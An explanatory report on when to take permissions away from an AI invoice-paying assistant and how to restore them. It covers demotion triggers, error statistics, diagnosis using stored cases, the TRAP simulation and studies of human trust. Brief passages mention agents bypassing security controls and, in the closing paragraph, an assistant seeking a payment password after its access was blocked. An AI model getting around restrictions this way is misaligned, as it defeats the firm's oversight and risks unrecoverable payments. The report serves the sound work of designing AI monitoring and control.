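Nearly all procedures for restoring an AI's permissions have only been proposed. The closest to a test is Shajari's trading program, which regained its order limit once simulated market conditions returned to normal. Nothing had been wrong with the program, so it didn't have to show that it had improved.

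### What triggers a demotion

Weber and Taneja demote an agent automatically if people correct too large a share of its outputs, or if new cases differ too much from those it has handled. The check for unfamiliar cases can trigger a demotion before the agent makes a mistake. The correction rate rises only after people notice mistakes, which they are less likely to do once the agent works alone.

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, lets any team member demote the AI without formal approval. A critical error, or an error rate above the limit for two review cycles in a row, triggers immediate demotion. The team must also demote the AI if it no longer has enough people to check the work. An assistant can therefore lose authority because its reviewers are on holiday, which seems right.

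A firm can look for problems before they affect a supplier. Khan and Kumar K S would demote an agent if it did worse on replayed tasks, for example after a model upgrade. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) includes sustained disagreement in shadow runs among its triggers for demotion, and proposes funding those runs with a percentage of the savings from automation. Ivers could keep deciding one invoice in 20 without seeing the assistant's answer. This would take a little time each month, but the firm would still have some independent evidence when it needed it.

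Taking authority away can do damage if it happens halfway through a job. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for governing robots, gives the example of a robot moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. Stopping the robot mid-lift could cause the injury that withdrawing its authority was meant to prevent, so the robot first brings the patient to a supported position and then hands over to a person. The invoice assistant needs a much simpler handover. If it loses permissions after asking a supplier about two missing chairs, someone has to read the reply.

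### When nothing has changed

Some demotions are bad luck. Suppose the assistant has a steady 2% error rate, and the firm demotes it whenever it makes three or more errors in a window of 50 invoices. The chance of that in any one window is

1 − (0.364 + 0.372 + 0.186) = 7.8%

where the numbers in brackets are the chances of no errors, one error and two errors. Over 12 windows, the chance of at least one demotion is 1 − 0.922¹², or 62%. An assistant that never gets any worse will probably lose its authority at some point in those 600 invoices.

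After a demotion, the assistant's next window will usually look better. A window that triggers a demotion contains 3.3 errors on average, and the window after it contains one. If somebody rewrites the assistant's instructions in between, the error rate will seem to fall from 6.5% to 2%, even if the new instructions have no effect. Almost any repair will appear to work, because the next window has a 92% chance of containing fewer than three errors.

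This also weakens the promotion formula that Weber and Taneja reuse for restoration. One of its conditions is that the correction rate be lower than it was three windows earlier. Our steady assistant normally meets that condition about 35% of the time, but it meets it about 94% of the time when the earlier window is the one that led to its demotion.

How likely is it that something has really gone wrong? Suppose the firm thinks that, in any given window, there is a 5% chance that the error rate has risen from 2% to 10%. The number of errors then matters a great deal:

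| Errors in 50 invoices | Chance that the error rate has risen to 10% |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 5 | 78% |

The firm can reduce false alarms by waiting for a second bad window, as *HAIF* does for ordinary errors. This cuts the chance of an undeserved demotion over 12 windows from 62% to about 6%. But if the error rate really has risen to 10%, the assistant will make about ten errors by the end of the second window. Waiting is sensible if the errors are small and reversible, but one payment to a fraudster is enough to justify demotion.

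To allow for chance, Eide and Holt quarantine a single bad reading. It doesn't lower the system's certified standard until a second reading confirms it or someone establishes that it wasn't a measurement error. They point out that a system judged forever by its worst reading can only lose authority, because every long record eventually contains a faulty reading. Quarantine makes more sense for a doubtful test score than for a wrong payment that shows on the bank statement.

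### Finding the cause

Suppose the assistant made four errors in its June window, three of them on goods that the supplier bills by the box. If only one invoice in 20 is billed that way, at least three of four random errors would fall on such invoices about once in 2,000 times. The firm noticed the pattern afterwards and could have noticed many others, so a coincidence is more likely than that figure suggests. The pattern is still a much better clue to the cause than the number of errors.

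Weber and Taneja distinguish three causes of drift: the person's standards have changed, the agent has got worse, or the scoring has changed. They give a different response to each but don't explain how to tell them apart. A firm with a good log can do most of this using stored cases:

| What changed | How to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | Rerun it on stored invoices and compare its old and new answers | Return to the previous release and review its work more often |
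| Ivers's standards | Ask Ivers to decide some old invoices again, with the old decisions hidden | Give the assistant examples of what Ivers wants now |
| The scoring | Score old decisions again under the current criteria | Correct the criteria and rescore the earlier record |
| The work | Look for new suppliers, layouts or currencies | Evaluate the assistant on the new kind of invoice |
| Perhaps nothing | All of the checks come up empty | Collect more cases before changing anything |

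The firm should rerun each stored invoice several times, since the model can give a different answer each time. It should also check the tools around the model, because a broken connection to the purchase orders would make a good assistant appear unreliable.

Proposals differ on what to do if the work itself has changed. Eide and Holt want the system tested again under the new conditions but would not reduce its authority, because the system hasn't got worse. Shajari's trading program did cut its order limit when the market changed, which is safer for the new kinds of cases. If Ivers starts buying from suppliers who invoice in Polish, the assistant's record on English invoices is very little evidence of how well it will handle the Polish ones, regardless of who is at fault. The firm can send the Polish invoices to Ivers and let the assistant keep paying the rest.

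In our example, we can settle the question with the stored cases, which show that Release 14, the version the firm used until May, reads a box of 12 as 12 items, while Release 15 reads it as one item.

### Which old evidence to keep

Before collecting new cases, the firm has to decide what a year of old ones is worth. Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change that can make an old grant out of date:

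| Kind of change | Example for the invoice assistant |
|---|---|
| What controls its behaviour | A new model, new instructions or a longer memory |
| What it can do | A new payment tool |
| Who does the work | It passes queries to a second agent |
| The stage of the task | It moves from drafting payments to sending them |
| What it trusts | A supplier's email becomes a standing instruction |
| What holds it back | The bank no longer asks for a second signature |

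The same list is useful for judging which earlier evidence still applies. If the AI gets a new payment tool, its record of past payments becomes less relevant, but its record of reading delivery notes stays almost as relevant as before. If the model itself is replaced, nearly all of the earlier evidence is in doubt.

Since release 15 caused the errors, the firm could go back to release 14, whose year of decisions is still evidence of how it performs. This is the easiest way to restore the AI's permissions if the vendor still offers that release and the invoices haven't changed much. A repaired release 16 would need its own evidence, though stored cases on which it matches release 14 could provide part of it.

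Results from before the demotion will keep arriving. If a supplier complains in August about a payment that release 15 made in May, the complaint should count against release 15's results for May. Jarmak warns that failures found after a review has closed will count as successes unless the earlier record is corrected. A firm that records complaints by the date they arrive may blame the repaired assistant for errors that the earlier release made.

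### From the failed cases to live work

The vendor sends release 16 in July. The firm first runs it on the four invoices that release 15 got wrong. Eide and Holt require this step: when a confirmed failure leads to a new certification, the certification tests must include that failure. Release 16 has to pass these tests, but passing proves little because the vendor knew the answers. The firm should also try it on every other stored invoice billed by the box, preferably including some that the vendor has never seen.

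The AI is next tested on new invoices in shadow mode. Under Wald's sequential method, a run of 35 invoices without an error would be 19 times as likely if the AI's error rate were 2% as it would be if the rate were 10%. If the AI made one error, it would take 55 invoices to reach the same strength of evidence. Ivers's department could supply 35 invoices in less than two weeks, but only about two of them would be billed by the box. Most of the evidence about the repaired fault therefore has to come from stored invoices, while the new ones show whether the repair broke something else.

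The June window shouldn't count towards those 35, because the firm chose to start testing then in response to bad results. It should stay in the overall record of release 15.

If release 16 passes, the firm restores authority in stages. Ivers might approve each payment for a month, after which the assistant could pay invoices under £500, then under £5,000. Software can order the demotion, but Weber and Taneja require a person to authorise the return. That person should see what caused the demotion, what the repair changed and how the assistant performed on both sets of cases. A falling error rate isn't enough, because it would fall by chance anyway.

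Eide and Holt describe a similar sequence, with an audit of the cause before the system regains its authority. In what they call shadow mode, a person confirms every consequential output before it takes effect, which makes it a supervised trial. The process never collects independent human decisions, so an assistant could regain its authority partly because its reviewer had grown used to agreeing with it. Eide and Holt report no test results for any part of the sequence.

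The reviewer may also have caused the original failure. *Making Agents More Consistent* proposes recording how long reviewers take, whether they open the evidence and how often they reject something. If a reviewer approves everything within seconds for a quarter, the system stops accepting new unattended work of that kind. This would occasionally penalise a reviewer whose assistant made no errors, so it would be fairer to test the reviewer with a few planted errors first.

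### A simulation of losing and regaining authority

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated a rule that takes authority away quickly and gives it back slowly. They call it the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy, or TRAP. At each time step, or interval, it calculates a readiness score from three numbers between 0 and 1:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

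There are six levels of authority, from 0 to 5, with boundaries at readiness scores of 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. An agent with a score of 0.52 would therefore start at level 3. After that, TRAP goes through these conditions in order:

| Condition | Effect |
|---|---|
| Readiness has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last interval | Authority drops at once to the level that readiness now supports |
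| Otherwise, readiness has been at least 0.05 above the top of the current level for three intervals in a row | Authority rises by one level |
| Neither | Authority stays where it is |

The study compared TRAP with several other policies, including a symmetric one that needs three intervals in a row to move in either direction. It ran every policy on the same 100 artificial histories (traces), each 100 intervals long. Conditions were stable for 40 intervals and bad for 20, then gradually improved.

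| Average result | TRAP | Symmetric policy |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first restriction | 0 intervals | 2 intervals |
| Time from the start of recovery to the first restoration | 10.7 intervals | 17.1 intervals |
| Share of restorations made while trust was below 0.60 | 55.5% | 48.0% |
| Time with too much authority during the bad period, after a sudden decline | 0.8 of 20 intervals | 9.8 of 20 |
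| The same, with the decline spread over 5 intervals | 18.9 of 20 | 10.1 of 20 |
| The same, spread over 10 intervals | 18.2 of 20 | 10.3 of 20 |
| The same, spread over 20 intervals | 15.9 of 20 | 9.9 of 20 |

"Too much authority" means a higher authority level than the current readiness score supports. TRAP performs very well when conditions collapse suddenly, but worse than the symmetric policy when they decline gradually.

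TRAP misses gradual declines because, as the table of conditions shows, it lowers authority only if readiness drops by more than 0.10 in a single interval. The total decline averaged about 0.31, so a sudden decline easily triggers a reduction. Spread over ten intervals, the same decline is about 0.03 per interval. The largest single drop in any of those traces was 0.094, so TRAP would leave authority unchanged however low readiness fell. An agent's readiness could fall from 0.52 to 0.21, which supports only level 1, and the agent would still hold level 3. When the decline took 10 or 20 intervals, TRAP didn't lower authority during the bad period in any of the 100 traces. The symmetric policy did better because it responds to how low the score is, regardless of how fast it fell.

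An invoice firm could make the same mistake by watching only for a sudden jump in errors. If the error rate rises by half a percentage point a month, it will go from 2% to 8% in a year without any single month looking alarming. The firm needs a fixed limit on the error rate as well as an alarm for sudden changes. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding such a limit to TRAP as a fallback but haven't tested it.

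TRAP's faster restoration is less impressive than it looks. Both policies use the same rule for moving up, so TRAP can take its first step sooner only by starting from a lower level, where the requirement for moving up is lower. This happened in 34 of the 99 traces in which both policies restored some authority, and in the other 65 they took the same time. An agent that starts lower also has more authority to regain, and the simulation results don't include the time to full restoration. The early steps came while trust was still recovering, which probably explains why more of them happened at low trust.

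The simulation also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is that a real agent that has stopped acting produces fewer results to calculate a trust score from. In the simulation, scores keep arriving after a restriction and don't depend on what the agent may do. The traces involved no actual agent, and the levels carried no actual permissions. The results reliably describe the algorithm, and the failure under gradual decline follows from its logic, but nobody should treat the figure of 10.7 intervals as a forecast.

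### How people react to an AI's mistakes

People who grant permissions have their own rules for reducing them, usually unwritten. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 American adults and removed two for invalid answers. They asked participants to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant made 20 decisions about whether the assistant could share some personal data, choosing between always, yes this time, no this time and never. In five of the 20, the assistant asked for data it didn't need.

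| Participants who | Requests without a mistake | Requests with a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Never chose "always share" | 17.2% | 25.6% |
| Never chose "never share" | 32.0% | 21.2% |

Fewer people gave the assistant a standing permission when it made mistakes, and more gave it a standing refusal. Only five requests were faulty, so participants had fewer chances to choose either option on those requests. That might explain part of the fall in standing permissions, but it makes the rise in standing refusals more convincing.

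The study compared two kinds of request and didn't follow people after a mistake, so it can't show how long their caution lasts. The caution also depended on spotting the mistake. Participants shared unneeded data 78.2% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, even though they had been warned that the assistant might ask for too much.

In experiments that track trust over time, trust falls sharply after an error and then recovers partly or fully. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, took 294 people through three rounds of financial advice. A single error accounted for about 14% of the variation in trust, a large effect for an experiment of this kind. Explanations after the error restored trust, in some cases above its starting level. People who knew more about finance lost more trust after the error and regained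 more after the explanation.

In *When Robots Say No* (2025), average trust in a robot fell from about 8 to between 4 and 5 when its behaviour let people down. By the end, trust had recovered to 7.89 among people who got an explanation and 6.21 among those who didn't. Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 90% of participants would give a robot another try after one failure, but only 63% would after two.

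The firm shouldn't accept Ivers's renewed confidence as evidence that the AI has improved. In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (Mou, Ye and Ma, 2026), 132 students invested virtual coins over seven rounds on a chatbot's advice, with losses preset in rounds four and six. Students kept their investments steadier when the chatbot talked like a friend than when it talked like a servant, although the losses were the same and a person was typing both chatbots' lines. An assistant that apologises nicely for a wrong payment may therefore get its permissions back sooner than it should.

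Users who have experienced a failure seem more forgiving of it. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 regular users of agents about different kinds of failure. On a five-point scale, willingness to delegate again was 0.87 points higher among those who had experienced a failure than among those who had only imagined it but thought it plausible. Those who had experienced it may have learned how to cope with it. But people who gave up on agents after a bad failure would not have qualified for the study, so it probably makes users look more forgiving than they are. The failure that most discouraged people from delegating again was an agent bypassing a security control.

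People may lose trust in an agent for some tasks and keep it for others. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) found that trust among students using a general-purpose agent varied by task and seemed to fall most for actions that were irreversible and visible to others. This is consistent with keeping separate records. If the assistant sends a customer an insulting email about a refund, Ivers has good reason to take away its email access but little reason to stop it matching delivery notes.

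### How much evidence restoration should need

Weber and Taneja use the same test for restoring permissions as for promotion. Eide and Holt set a stricter test after a revocation, a full new certification that includes the known failures. TRAP is also stricter the second time, though perhaps not by design. An agent that starts with a readiness of 0.52 gets level 3 immediately. If it drops to level 2 and then recovers to 0.52, it stays at level 2 because it now needs 0.55 for three intervals in a row.

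There are good reasons to ask for more evidence after a demotion. The demotion suggests that something may be wrong, and a clean record has to outweigh it. A bad AI that can keep retaking the test may also pass eventually by luck. Restoring permissions a month late takes some staff time, whereas restoring them a month early could lead to a payment that nobody can recover. Eide and Holt use this difference to justify reducing permissions automatically but expanding them more slowly and with human approval.

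Some would add that trust is harder to rebuild than to build. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* argues that trust can fall below its starting level after a failure, so rebuilding it takes longer. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) found something similar in AI models, which kept checking a partner that had failed early for longer than they took to trust a reliable one. This matters for whether anyone will use the assistant, but the firm can't use it to work out how many invoices the assistant needs to get right.

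The objections are also serious. A steady, competent assistant has a 62% chance of being demoted within 12 windows under the rule above. If each return is harder than the last, good assistants will gradually lose their authority through bad luck. Harsh rules also discourage honesty. Eide and Holt warn that operators who expect a suspension to be permanent have a reason to avoid detection. Ivers, who would have to take back 100 invoices a month, might quietly fix a wrong payment instead of reporting it.

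The firm can satisfy both sides by keeping the required confidence the same and letting the amount of evidence vary. Suppose it authorises the assistant once it is 99% sure that the error rate is 1% and not 5%. The number of clean cases it needs depends on how sure it is when the count starts (the starting figures are invented):

| Situation | Chance at the start that the error rate is 1% | Clean cases needed |
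|---|---|---|
| First authorisation | 90% | 59 |
| Demotion, cause unknown | 50% | 112 |
| Demotion, cause found and repaired | 80% | 78 |
| Demotion that looks like chance, after a long good record | 95% | 41 |

An unexplained failure nearly doubles the evidence required to restore an assistant's permissions. Finding and fixing the cause reduces the requirement by 34 cases, which gives the firm a reason to investigate rather than wait for the problem to go away. An assistant that was probably just unlucky can regain its permissions sooner than a new one could earn them. To prevent people from choosing a starting figure that suits them, someone other than the vendor or Ivers should set it, and failed attempts should stay in the record.

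If the assistant went looking for a payment password after the firm blocked its access, 112 correct invoices wouldn't show that it had stopped trying to get around restrictions. To test that, the firm would have to recreate the blocked access, keeping the real accounts out of reach, and see what the assistant did. Until the firm had a convincing explanation for the behavior, it would be wise to leave the assistant with read-only access, even if its calculations were accurate.
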